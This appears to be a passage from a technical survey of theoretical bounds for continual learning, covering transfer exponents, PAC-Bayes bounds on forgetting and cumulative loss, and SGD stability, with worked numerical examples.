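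*Learning Dynamic Representations via An Optimally-Weighted Maximum Mean Discrepancy Optimization Framework* (2025) also uses features to bound the risk on the previous task after an update. The bound depends on the discrepancy between the feature distributions of the old and updated models, and the paper adds a training penalty to keep these distributions close. Keeping them close does not by itself guarantee low risk. If an update swapped the features of all zeros and all ones, and the two digits were equally common, the overall distribution could stay the same while the classifier got every answer wrong.

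The 2023 follow-up adds "active forgetting", one form of which pulls all parameters towards zero while the network learns a new task. This reduces the norm in the capacity margin. In experiments it raised average accuracy, mainly by improving the learning of new tasks, but did not help joint training. A smaller capacity margin should help joint training as well, so the gain probably comes from weakening the constraints that old tasks place on the network.

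### Transfer that narrows the search

Old tasks can also reduce the capacity that a new task requires. Benavides-Prado and Riddle (2022), in *A Theory for Knowledge Transfer in Continual Learning*, assume that the inputs of any task are a transformation of the inputs of any other, as with rotated digits. They group models that differ only by such a transformation. The learner uses the old tasks to choose a group, then uses the new task's data to choose a model within it. Let $d_{\max}$ be the largest VC dimension of any group. If the old tasks have enough samples, the new task needs

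$$n\ge\frac{64}{\epsilon_1^2}\Big(2d_{\max}\log\frac{12}{\epsilon_1}+\log\frac8\delta\Big)$$

samples to bring its excess risk below $2(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)$, where $\epsilon_2$ depends on the old tasks' samples.

If the transformations are the four quarter turns of an image, a group contains at most four models, so its VC dimension is at most 2. For $\epsilon_1=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the new task then needs about 155,000 samples. For a search through a whole class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the same formula gives 61 million.

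The old tasks have to supply the rest of the information. The number of samples they need depends on a capacity that falls as the number of tasks grows. According to a condition quoted in *Model Zoo*, this capacity becomes small when the number of tasks divided by its logarithm is at least the VC dimension of the whole class. With a VC dimension of 1,000, that requires more than 9,000 tasks. The learner must also choose the group that best fits all the old training sets, and *Model Zoo* acknowledges that a neural network might need some old data to do this.

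Benavides-Prado and Riddle's theorem for a whole sequence of tasks does not prove that transfer reduces risk. For task $i$ of $n$, the risk with transfer is at most the risk without it plus $(i-1)\epsilon_f+(n-i)\epsilon_b$, where $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_b$ are average error terms for forward and backward transfer. They interpret the growing difference between the two sides of the inequality as a growing benefit, but that difference is only an upper limit on how much transfer can increase the risk. If both error terms are 0.01, this limit reaches 1 for every task once there are 101 tasks.

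The experiment used a small network and 30 noisy points from each of four functions: three straight lines and a parabola. Fit was measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that the model explains. Transfer from the second line back to the first raised $R^2$ on the first from 0.85 to 0.96, and forward transfer to the second raised $R^2$ on the second from 0.87 to 0.89. Transfer from the first line to the parabola lowered $R^2$ on the parabola from 0.78 to 0.43. The theory assumes that tasks are related, and in this experiment transfer worsened the fit where that assumption failed.

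### When another task's samples help

*Model Zoo* uses a more gradual measure of relatedness, the transfer exponent, which it takes from work by Steve Hanneke and Samory Kpotufe. Task $i$ has transfer exponent $\rho\ge1$ towards task $j$ if every model $w$ in the class satisfies

$$R_j(w)-R_j(w_i^*)\le c\,\big(R_i(w)-R_i(w_i^*)\big)^{1/\rho},$$

where $w_i^*$ is the single-task solution of task $i$ and $c$ is a constant. With $\rho=1$ and $c=1$, an excess risk of 0.01 on task $i$ guarantees that the model is at most 0.01 worse on task $j$ than $w_i^*$ is. With $\rho=2$ the guarantee is only 0.1. If excess risk falls with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times the data on task $i$ itself, and halving the guarantee on task $j$ takes sixteen times the data when $\rho=2$. More samples of task $i$ cannot remove the excess risk of $w_i^*$ on task $j$, however small the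 exponent. The exponent can also differ in the two directions, so task $i$ may help task $j$ more than task $j$ helps task $i$.

Now suppose a learner wants a good model for task 1 and trains jointly on the $k$ tasks most closely related to it, including task 1, with $m$ samples each. If $\hat w$ has an average training error of $\hat e$, its excess risk on task 1 is at most

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\big(R_1(w_i^*)-R_1(w_1^*)\big)+c\left(\hat e+c'\sqrt{\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{km}}\right)^{1/\rho_{\max}},$$

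where $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest exponent among the tasks and $c'$ is another constant. The published statement also divides the term after the plus sign by $k$, but the proof does not support this.

The sum measures how badly the other tasks' solutions perform on task 1, and it grows as less related tasks are added. The sampling term shrinks with more samples but grows with the exponent. Suppose $\hat e=0$, $c=1$ and the sampling term for task 1 alone is 0.20. A second task whose best model has an excess risk of 0.1 on task 1 adds 0.05 to the sum. With an exponent of 1, the sampling term falls to 0.14 and the total to 0.19, a slight improvement. With an exponent of 2, the sampling term rises to 0.38 and the total to 0.43.

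*Model Zoo* shows experimentally that adding a task can reduce accuracy on another, which a larger bound alone does not prove. Each of the 20 tasks was to tell apart the five classes in one category of CIFAR-100, and the networks learned various sets of tasks jointly. Accuracy on outdoor man-made objects was good with 11 tasks, dropped sharply when a twelfth was added, recovered with the fourteenth and dropped again with the seventeenth. Accuracy on food containers was highest when that task was trained alone. The theorem suggests choosing separately, for each task, which others to train it with, but computing the exponents is about as hard as training on all the tasks. The paper's algorithm instead trains a small model at each stage on the new task and some old ones, favouring old tasks with a high training loss. It needs stored data from old tasks, and it must be told the task's identity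 at test time. On these 20 tasks it reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for one jointly trained network and 80.7% for separate networks.

### Two Gaussians

A distance can be large even when the tasks are almost the same. Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, take two tasks with the same correct linear rule. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, with variance 1 in task 1 and variance $s^2>1$ in task 2, so the second task's inputs are just the first task's inputs multiplied by $s$. Under squared loss, models with parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$ differ by $\|\theta-\theta'\|^2$ on task 1 and by $s^2\|\theta-\theta'\|^2$ on task 2. The distance that corresponds to $d$ is therefore

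$$(s^2-1)\,\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)$ is the largest distance between any two parameter vectors in the class.

The excess risk on task 1 is at most $\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)^2$, so the bound is useless once $s$ reaches $\sqrt2$. Any model's excess risk on task 1 is its excess risk on task 2 divided by $s^2$. A learner that does well on task 2 therefore does even better on task 1, and increasing $s$ widens this advantage but makes the bound worse. The transfer exponent describes the example better. It is 1 in both directions, with constant $c = 1$ from task 2 to task 1 and $c = s^2$ from task 1 to task 2.

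How serious the problem is depends on the distance and the loss. The table compares four distances for inputs with a single dimension.

| Distance | Value at $s=10$ | As $s$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in squared difference between two linear models, with $\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)=1$ | 99 | Grows like $s^2$ |
| Earth mover's distance | 7.2 | Grows like $s$ |
| Total variation | 0.80 | Approaches 1 |
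| Largest change in disagreement between two yes-no rules that split at zero | 0 | Stays at 0 |

The earth mover's distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Enabling Green Wireless Communications with Neuromorphic Continual Learning* (2025) uses it in place of the older discrepancy. Its bound also contains the loss between the two tasks' best models, and the paper assumes that this loss is related to the distance between the distributions. The two digit questions are a counterexample, because they have identical images but different best models.

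Peng and colleagues conclude that a theory should describe how tasks depend on each other. Their bounds assume that one predictor is correct for all tasks and that later inputs are transformations of earlier ones. The bounds grow only with the logarithm of $s$.

### Large networks

Capacity margins are even less informative at practical sample sizes. Suppose the single network in the *CoSCL* experiment has a VC dimension equal to its 837,000 parameters. Each task has 2,500 training images, so $n/D$ is far below 1 and the formula does not apply. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 540 million images per task. Rademacher complexity is also uninformative for a network that can fit any labels. Such a network can have a loss of 1 wherever the random sign is positive and 0 elsewhere, so $\mathfrak R_n=1/2$ and the bound allows a generalisation gap of 1.

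These measures cover every model in the class, including networks that memorise meaningless data, whereas training on real data reaches only some of these models. The measures can also rise when forgetting falls. A larger network has a larger capacity margin, yet Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which wider networks forget less. Benavides-Prado and Riddle acknowledge that VC dimension may be unsuitable for deep networks and suggest theories of very wide networks as an alternative.

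Researchers mostly use the bounds to guide the design of methods. *Model Zoo* uses the theorem to argue for dividing tasks among several models instead of pooling them all. *CoSCL* measures flatness and the distance between features, and tries to improve both. Both methods raised accuracy, which is evidence for the methods but does not make the bounds tighter. The inequality with $d$ and $\lambda$ has a firmer use. It shows that a learner without old data has to assume that the old and current tasks have close inputs and that some model does well on both, because otherwise small error on the current task gives no information about error on the old one.

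Newer bounds replace the capacity of the whole model class with quantities that depend on the actual training. Some use a probability distribution over models. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) instead uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It applies this measure to differences between losses on training and test samples. These differences are single numbers, so they are much easier to handle than a network's full set of parameters. The paper also compares the resulting bounds on real datasets.

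## PAC-Bayes bounds on forgetting and on cumulative loss

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the capacity margin with one that depends on how far training moves the learner from its starting point. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a small error. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s.

### A distribution over models

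The learner chooses a probability distribution $Q$ over models instead of a single model, and draws a model from $Q$ whenever it makes a prediction. Its risk is the average $R(Q)=\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}R(w)$, and $\hat R(Q)$ is the corresponding average of the empirical risk. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes another distribution $P$, the prior. The distribution $Q$ that it chooses after seeing the data is the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

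$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}.$$

The divergence is zero if $Q$ and $P$ are equal, and infinite if $Q$ puts probability on models that have zero probability under $P$. If $P$ spreads its probability evenly over $M$ models and $Q$ puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is $\log M$, the same quantity as in the simplest bound.

The proofs rest on the change-of-measure inequality, which limits an average under $Q$ by an average under $P$. For any bounded function $\varphi$ of the model,

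$$\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\,\varphi(w)\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\mathbb E_{w\sim P}\,e^{\varphi(w)}.$$

To prove the inequality, we multiply $P(w)$ by $e^{\varphi(w)}$ and rescale the result to a probability distribution $P_\varphi$. The right side minus the left is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\varphi)$, which is never negative. The two sides are equal when $Q=P_\varphi$.

Alquier uses this inequality to derive a bound due to Olivier Catoni for a single task with $n$ samples and losses between 0 and $C$. Choose a number $\lambda>0$ before seeing the data and set $\varphi=\lambda(R-\hat R)$. For any fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the expected value of $e^{\lambda(R-\hat R)}$ over random training sets to $e^{\lambda^2C^2/8n}$. The same limit holds for the average over $P$, because $P$ does not depend on the data. A positive random quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its expected value with probability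 at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior therefore satisfies

$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda C^2}{8n}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ reduces the penalty for moving away from the prior but increases the last term. With $C=1$, $n=10{,}000$, $\lambda=200$, $\delta=0.05$ and a KL divergence of 4, the margin is $0.02+0.015+0.0025$, or about 0.037. The best $\lambda$ for these numbers is about 750, which halves the margin to 0.019.

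The guarantee applies to a randomly drawn model. Pentina and Lampert (2013) point out in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* that, for linear classifiers with a Gaussian posterior, the model at the posterior's mean has at most twice the error of the randomly drawn one.

### The posterior as the next prior

The value of the bound depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the prior and posterior are Gaussians with standard deviation 0.1 in every direction. If their centres are a distance $r$ apart, the KL divergence is $r^2/0.02$, so a divergence of 4 corresponds to centres only 0.28 apart. If the prior is centred at zero and training moves the posterior's centre a distance of 10 away, the divergence is 5,000, and the margin is 0.50 even with the best $\lambda$.

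A learner with only one task can set aside part of its data to train a better prior, whereas a continual learner gets one from its earlier tasks. The posterior $Q_1$ depends on the data from task 1 but not on the data from task 2, so it is a valid prior for task 2. If the two tasks have similar solutions, the posterior for task 2 can stay close to $Q_1$. The overview *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) describes Bayesian continual learning in the same way. The learner takes the previous posterior as its prior, multiplies it by the likelihood of the new data, and rescales the result.

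Pentina and Lampert were early in applying PAC-Bayes theory to learning many tasks, but with a different goal. They assume that nature draws $T$ tasks independently from one unknown distribution over tasks. The learner uses them to find a good prior for tasks it has not yet seen. It starts with a distribution $\mathcal P$ over priors and adjusts it to a distribution $\mathcal Q$. With $n$ samples per task, its expected risk on a new task exceeds its average empirical risk on the observed tasks by at most

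$$\Big(\frac1{\sqrt T}+\frac1{T\sqrt n}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\frac1{T\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^T\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P)+\text{const}.$$

The constant depends on $T$, $n$ and $\delta$, and goes to zero as both $T$ and $n$ grow. More tasks reduce the uncertainty about which prior is good, but they do not remove the part of the margin that comes from learning each task from its own samples. With 10,000 samples per task, $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)=1$, an average task divergence of 4 and $\delta=0.05$, the total margin is 0.52 for 100 tasks and 0.09 for 10,000 tasks.

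Each task here has its own posterior, which later tasks do not change. The theorem therefore concerns transfer to future tasks and involves no forgetting.

### A bound on old-task risk

Friedman and Meir study a learner that keeps one distribution and updates it from $Q_1$ to $Q_2$ on the data of task 2. They want to bound $R_1(Q_2)$, its risk on the old task. The derivation follows Catoni's, with $Q_1$ as the prior and $\varphi=\lambda(R_1-\hat R_2)$, the old task's risk minus the new task's empirical risk. Change of measure gives

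$$R_1(Q_2)\le\hat R_2(Q_2)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_2\|Q_1)}{\lambda}+\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E_{w\sim Q_1}e^{\lambda(R_1(w)-\hat R_2(w))}.$$

Now write $R_1-\hat R_2$ as $(R_1-R_2)+(R_2-\hat R_2)$. Hoeffding's inequality handles the second difference exactly as before, while the first does not depend on the training set of task 2. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over that training set,

$$R_1(Q_2)\le\hat R_2(Q_2)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_2\|Q_1)}{\lambda}+\mathrm{dis}+\frac{\lambda C^2}{8n}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda},$$

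where the disagreement term is

$$\mathrm{dis}=\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E_{w\sim Q_1}e^{\lambda(R_1(w)-R_2(w))}.$$

Subtracting $R_1(Q_1)$ from both sides turns this into a bound on forgetting. With more than two tasks, the same argument works if the average risk on all old tasks replaces $R_1$ and the latest posterior replaces $Q_1$.

The disagreement term lies between the mean and the maximum of $R_1(w)-R_2(w)$ over the models in $Q_1$. It is close to the mean for small $\lambda$ and approaches the maximum as $\lambda$ grows, because the exponential then gives most weight to models that do much worse on task 1 than on task 2.

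This example uses the first two tasks from the table of invented error rates. Suppose that after task 1 about 98.2% of the probability is on models with a risk of 0.10 on task 1 and 0.45 on task 2. The remaining 1.8%, or $e^{-4}$, is on models with risks of 0.25 and 0.12. Training on task 2 moves all the probability to this second group, so the KL divergence is 4. With the same $C$, $n$, $\lambda$ and $\delta$ as above, and an empirical risk of 0.12, the bound is as follows.

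| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Empirical risk on task 2, $\hat R_2(Q_2)$ | 0.12 |
| Movement from the old posterior, $\mathrm{KL}(Q_2\|Q_1)/\lambda$ | 0.02 |
| Disagreement between the tasks | 0.11 |
| Sampling error, $\lambda C^2/8n$ | 0.0025 |
| Confidence, $\log(1/\delta)/\lambda$ | 0.015 |
| Bound on the risk on task 1 | 0.267 |

The true risk on task 1 is 0.25. The bound is almost exact because the movement and disagreement terms add up to 0.13, the difference between the final models' risks on the two tasks. Computing the disagreement term required knowing these models' risk on task 1, which is the number the bound is supposed to limit.

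### What to do about the unknown term

The learner cannot compute the disagreement term from the data of task 2 alone. To estimate it, the learner could draw models from $Q_1$ and record their errors while it still has the data of task 1, then test the same models on task 2. In the example, however, 50 draws have a 40% chance of including none of the models to which training later moves. The estimate would then be $-0.35$, and the "bound" on the risk would be negative. With a KL divergence in the thousands, as is common for networks, these models may have a probability of $e^{-1000}$ under $Q_1$, and no practical number of draws would include one.

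The alternative is to assume a limit on how much any model's risk can differ between the two tasks. This brings back the task distances of earlier bounds, along with their weaknesses. Peng and colleagues use their example of the two Gaussians to criticise several bounds, including Friedman and Meir's. They also object that general bounds of this type need not go to zero with unlimited data. More samples allow a larger $\lambda$, which removes the other margins but pushes the disagreement term towards its maximum.

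The bound is still useful for training, because the disagreement term depends on $Q_1$ and the two tasks but not on $Q_2$. Once $Q_1$ and $\lambda$ are fixed, the learner can minimise the bound by minimising

$$\hat R_2(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_1)}{\lambda},$$

which needs only the new data and the old posterior. The bound thus supports methods that penalise movement from the previous solution. It also measures memory in a way that the bounds from task distance alone do not, because a learner that starts afresh on task 2 will usually end far from $Q_1$ and have a large KL term. Friedman and Meir state the result for any model and any training algorithm that stores no old examples.

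### Gibbs posteriors and the covariance condition

The distribution that minimises this expression is the Gibbs posterior. It multiplies the probability of each model by a factor that falls exponentially with the model's training loss:

$$Q_2(w)\propto Q_1(w)\,e^{-\lambda\hat R_2(w)}.$$

If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and $\lambda=n$, this is Bayes' rule. A learner that starts from a prior $P$ and uses the same $\lambda$ for every task has, after $T$ tasks,

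$$Q_T(w)\propto P(w)\,e^{-\lambda(\hat R_1(w)+\dots+\hat R_T(w))}.$$

This product does not depend on the order of the tasks, and joint training would give the same distribution. For the two quadratic losses with minima at 0 and 2, and a very wide prior, $Q_2$ is a Gaussian centred at the joint solution $\theta=1.5$. The learner has to store a whole distribution, which for quadratic losses requires only a centre and a curvature matrix. But nobody can compute the exact distribution for a deep network, and approximating it after each task can make the result depend on the order again.

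Friedman and Meir prove a cap on the old-task risk of this learner that contains no disagreement term. Pick a task $i$ and let $g(w)$ be the product of the factors from all the other tasks. Their condition is that $e^{-\lambda\hat R_i(w)}$ and $g(w)$ have non-negative covariance when $w$ comes from the original prior. In other words, untrained models that happen to do well on the other tasks must not tend to do badly on task $i$. The expected risk over random training sets then satisfies

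$$\mathbb E\,R_i(Q_T)\le R_i(P)+\frac{\lambda C^2}{8n}.$$

Since order does not matter, one can prove this by treating task $i$ as though it came last. Let $Q_{-i}$ be the Gibbs posterior after all the other tasks. Catoni's argument, with $Q_{-i}$ as the prior and expectations in place of a failure probability, bounds the expected risk by the expected value of

$$\hat R_i(Q_T)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_T\|Q_{-i})}{\lambda}=-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E_{w\sim Q_{-i}}e^{-\lambda\hat R_i(w)},$$

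plus $\lambda C^2/8n$. Non-negative covariance means that the average of $e^{-\lambda\hat R_i}$ is at least as large under $Q_{-i}$ as under $P$. Replacing $Q_{-i}$ with $P$ can therefore only increase the right side, which is then at most $\hat R_i(P)$ because the exponential function is convex. Neither the number of tasks nor their order appears anywhere in the result.

The cap is weak, however, because $R_i(P)$ is the risk of an untrained model, which is about 0.5 in binary classification. For $\lambda=200$ and $n=10{,}000$, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the risk is at most 0.5025, which would usually be true even of a learner that had forgotten everything.

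Stopping the proof one step earlier gives a stronger result. The expected risk on task $i$ is at most the expected value of

$$-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E_{w\sim P}\,e^{-\lambda\hat R_i(w)},$$

plus $\lambda C^2/8n$. This is the guarantee that the same argument gives a Gibbs learner trained from scratch on task $i$ alone. If 1% of the models in the prior make no training errors on task $i$ and the rest are wrong half the time, it comes to about 0.026 instead of 0.5025. Under the covariance condition, the later tasks therefore do not worsen the guarantee for an old one, although they may still worsen the actual risk.

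The condition is demanding when $\lambda$ is large, because the exponential factors then single out the very best models for each task. Take two tasks whose joint gaps, measured on the training losses, add up to $G>0$. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the prior probabilities of the models with the lowest training loss on each task. No model's total loss is less than $G$ above the sum of the two minima, so the covariance is certainly negative once

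$$\lambda>\frac{\log(1/p_1p_2)}{G}.$$

For probabilities of 1% and a total gap of 0.4, this happens above $\lambda=23$. The condition therefore practically requires the training losses to share a minimiser at the large values of $\lambda$ that make the other margins small. A shared minimiser is not always enough, because models that are best for both tasks may be rarer under the prior than independence would imply.

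With negative covariance, the old-task risk can exceed the cap. Suppose the prior gives probability one half to each of two models. Model A is always right on task 1 and always wrong on task 2, and model B is the reverse. The prior's risk is 0.5 on both tasks. After one training set from each task, the models are still equally likely. After a second training set from task 2, model B is $e^{\lambda}$ times as likely as model A, and the risk on task 1 is almost 1. Forgetting then depends on how many tasks of each kind the learner has seen.

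### Cumulative loss

A second paper, by Friedman and Meir, *PAC-Bayes bounds for cumulative loss in Continual Learning* (2026), measures how well the learner does on each new task just after training on it. The cumulative loss is the sum

$$R_1(Q_1)+R_2(Q_2)+\dots+R_T(Q_T).$$

Each posterior is now evaluated on the task whose data the learner has just used, so Catoni's bound applies directly, with the previous posterior as the prior. Applying it task by task, and multiplying the exponential factors instead of adding up failure probabilities, gives a simple bound on the average:

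$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^TR_i(Q_i)\le\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T\Big(\hat R_i(Q_i)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|Q_{i-1})}{\lambda}\Big)+\frac{\lambda C^2}{8n}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda T},$$

where $Q_0$ is the original prior. There is no disagreement term, so the learner can compute every term as it goes along. It only has to add the empirical risk and the KL divergence from each task to a running total.

Earlier tasks can help by reducing the KL terms of later ones. In the Gaussian example, the first posterior had a divergence of 5,000 from the original prior. If each of 99 later tasks adds only 4, the average divergence over the 100 tasks is 54, and the best $\lambda$ gives a margin of 0.052 instead of 0.50. If the learner used the original prior for every task, with a divergence of 5,000 each time, the margin would stay at 0.50. If the tasks have very different solutions, however, the previous posterior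 can be a worse prior than the original one.

With $\lambda$ fixed, the term $\lambda C^2/8n$ does not shrink as tasks accumulate. Friedman and Meir also derive versions of the bound that converge as the number of tasks grows. They contrast their setting, where all samples within a task come from one distribution, with earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for online learning by Maxime Haddouche and Benjamin Guedj, which are more pessimistic because an adversary may choose every sample. *PAC-Bayes bounds for cumulative loss in Continual Learning* describes its result as the first general upper bound on learning plasticity, the ability to keep learning new tasks, and reports informative values on several image problems.

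For Gibbs posteriors there is also a limit as both the number of tasks and the samples per task go to infinity. Let $w_{1:i-1}^*$ be the joint solution of the first $i-1$ tasks and $w_{i-1}^*$ the single-task solution of the latest of them. The average cumulative loss is then at most the limit of

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=2}^T\min\big\{R_i(w_{1:i-1}^*),\,R_i(w_{i-1}^*)\big\}.$$

Both reference models predate task $i$, so the limit depends on how well old solutions transfer to the next task. If tasks change slowly, the previous solution is nearly right, and Friedman and Meir find a penalty proportional to the rate of change.

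The order of the tasks also affects the limit. In this version of the two quadratic tasks, $\theta$ is restricted to between 0 and 2 so that the losses stay bounded. If the first half of the sequence is all task 1 and the second half is all task 2, the previous solution is optimal except at the switch, and the limit is zero. If the tasks alternate, the previous solution is always optimal for the wrong task. The joint solution does better, with risks of 1.125 and 0.375, and the limit is their average, 0.75, which equals the average joint gap.

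This guarantee is modest for a learner with unlimited data, because training from scratch on each task could then reach every single-task solution and zero cumulative loss in both sequences. Past tasks help most when samples are scarce, and in that case the KL terms describe the benefit better than the limit does.

### How the two objectives differ

In the table of risks by stage of training, cumulative loss is the sum of the diagonal entries, and old-task risk is the average of the bottom row, excluding its last entry. The diagonal entries were 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08, averaging 0.10, while the old-task risk was 0.25. A learner can therefore have a very low cumulative loss even if it forgets every task as soon as the next one arrives.

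A user who needs the final model to work on every task has to control both quantities, because

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^TR_i(Q_T)=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^TR_i(Q_i)+\frac{T-1}{T}F_T.$$

In the table, the final average of 0.193 consists of 0.10 from learning and 0.093 from forgetting. The learner can bound the learning part from the data it has at the time. To bound forgetting, the PAC-Bayes bound needs either an assumption about how the tasks are related or some information about the old tasks' risks. Stored examples can supply this information, and mutual-information bounds for replay take it into account.

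## Bounds from the stability of gradient descent

PAC-Bayes bounds hold however the learner chooses its posterior, so they do not use the details of how a network is trained. Most networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly draws a random training sample and moves the parameters a small step, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the loss on that sample. Since each step uses only one of the $n$ samples, each sample has little influence on the final model unless training is very long. Algorithmic stability arguments use this limited influence to bound the generalisation gap. The bound applies to a single model and requires neither a prior nor a capacity measure.

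### Changing one training sample

Train a model twice, with the same starting point and the same random draws, but replace one training sample before the second run. Let $w$ and $w'$ be the final models. The algorithm is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for any training set and any replacement,

$$\sup_z\,\mathbb E\big[f(w;z)-f(w';z)\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where the expectation is over the random draws.

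An $\varepsilon$-stable algorithm has an expected generalisation gap of at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. This holds because, if we replace a training sample with a fresh one and retrain, the old sample is unseen data for the new model, and stability limits how much the loss on it can change. Stability does not guarantee low risk, since an algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly stable.

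When a model learns a sequence of tasks, the replaced sample may belong to an old task, so Zheng and colleagues define two stability constants for task $i$. The constant $\varepsilon_{i,i}$ limits the change in loss just after the model has learned task $i$, and $\varepsilon_{T,i}$ limits it after the model has learned all $T$ tasks.

### Three parts of forgetting

Adding and subtracting the two training losses splits forgetting on task $i$ exactly:

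$$R_i(w_T)-R_i(w_i)=\underbrace{R_i(w_T)-\hat R_i(w_T)}_{\text{gap at the end}}+\underbrace{\hat R_i(w_T)-\hat R_i(w_i)}_{\text{rise in training loss}}-\underbrace{\big(R_i(w_i)-\hat R_i(w_i)\big)}_{\text{gap when learned}}.$$

In the table of invented error rates, the risk on task 1 rose from 0.10 to 0.30. Suppose the error on its training set rose from 0.04 to 0.22. The three parts are then 0.08, 0.18 and 0.06, and forgetting is $0.08+0.18-0.06=0.20$.

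Stability limits only the size of each gap, so Zheng and colleagues add all three parts:

$$F_T\le\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(\varepsilon_{T,i}+\varepsilon_{i,i}+\mathbb E[\hat R_i(w_T)-\hat R_i(w_i)]\big),$$

where $F_T$ is now an expected value. Even with perfect knowledge of the two gaps, this would give 0.32 in the example instead of 0.20.

### How the effect of a changed sample spreads

Zheng and colleagues assume that the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in parameter space, and its gradient by at most $\beta$. Suppose also that the loss is convex. If both runs take a step on the same sample, and the loss on it is quadratic with curvature $h$, the step multiplies the distance between the two models by $|1-\eta h|$. Convexity and the bound on the gradient's change keep $h$ between 0 and $\beta$, so this factor is at most 1 when $\eta\le2/\beta$. Under the same limit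 on $\eta$, the distance cannot grow for other convex, smooth losses either.

The runs can therefore only move apart when SGD draws the replaced sample, which has probability $1/n$ at each step on task $i$. Both gradients have length at most $L$, so such a step adds at most $2\eta L$ to the distance. Every later task has identical data in the two runs and cannot push them further apart. Multiplying the expected distance by $L$ gives the same bound for both constants:

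$$\varepsilon_{i,i},\ \varepsilon_{T,i}\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\eta_{i,t},$$

where $N$ is the number of steps per task and $\eta_{i,t}$ is the learning rate at step $t$ of task $i$. However many tasks follow, the bound on the old task's gap stays the same.

A model can forget a task and still have a small generalisation gap on it at the end of training. If the curvature is always positive, later steps shrink the distance between the runs until the final model barely depends on the old sample. The model may then do equally badly on the old task's training data and on fresh data, in which case the forgetting appears as a rise in training loss.

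Neural networks have non-convex losses. Where the curvature is $-\beta$, a step multiplies the distance by $1+\eta\beta$. At a constant rate of 0.01 with $\beta=1$, 1,000 such steps would multiply it by about 21,000. Zheng and colleagues give non-convex bounds only for learning rates that decay, and compare two schedules. Under per-task decay, the rate is $c/t$ at step $t$ of each task, so it jumps back to $c$ whenever a new task starts. Under continuous decay, it is $c/k$, where $k$ counts all steps since the start of the first task. The later tasks then multiply the distance by at most

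$$(eN)^{c\beta(T-i)}\ \text{(per-task decay)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad(T/i)^{c\beta}\ \text{(continuous decay)}.$$

With $c=0.1$, $\beta=1$, $N=1{,}000$ and nine later tasks, these factors are about 1,200 and 1.26.

For losses between 0 and 1, both stability constants are also at most $N/n$, because the two runs are identical unless SGD draws the replaced sample. This cap holds regardless of amplification, but it is useless once a learner takes more steps than it has samples, because it then exceeds 1. With $c=\beta=L=1$, $N=1{,}000$, $n=5{,}000$ and ten tasks, the final gap on the second task is at most 0.2 under per-task decay, which is the cap, and at most 0.002 under continuous decay.

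### Gradient alignment

The remaining part is the rise in the old task's training loss. In expectation, one step on a later task $j$ changes the training loss of task $i$ by at most

$$-\eta\,\big\langle\nabla\hat R_i(w),\nabla\hat R_j(w)\big\rangle+\frac{\beta L^2\eta^2}{2}.$$

The inner product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that helps the new task also helps the old one. The cumulative gradient alignment is the sum of $\eta$ times the expected inner product over all later steps. Let $\bar G$ be its average over the old tasks. For convex losses, $F_T$ is at most $-\bar G$ plus the two terms in this table.

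| Learning rate | Curvature term | Generalisation gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, $c$ | $\frac{\beta c^2L^2NT}{4}$ | $\frac{4cL^2N}{n}$ |
| Per-task decay, $c/t$ | $\frac{\beta c^2L^2T}{4}\big(2-\frac1N\big)$ | $\frac{4cL^2\ln(eN)}{n}$ |
| Continuous decay, $c/k$ | $\frac{\beta c^2L^2}{2N(T-1)}\big(\ln(T-1)+\frac1T\big)$ | $\frac{4cL^2\ln(eN(T-1))}{n(T-1)}$ |

The table below uses $L=\beta=1$, $c=0.01$, $N=1{,}000$, $n=5{,}000$ and $T=10$. Its last column gives the largest possible value of $|\bar G|$, given that no gradient has norm greater than $L$.

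| Learning rate | Curvature term | Generalisation gaps | Largest possible alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.008 | 50 |
| Per-task decay | 0.0005 | 0.00006 | 0.37 |
| Continuous decay | 0.00000001 | 0.000009 | 0.009 |

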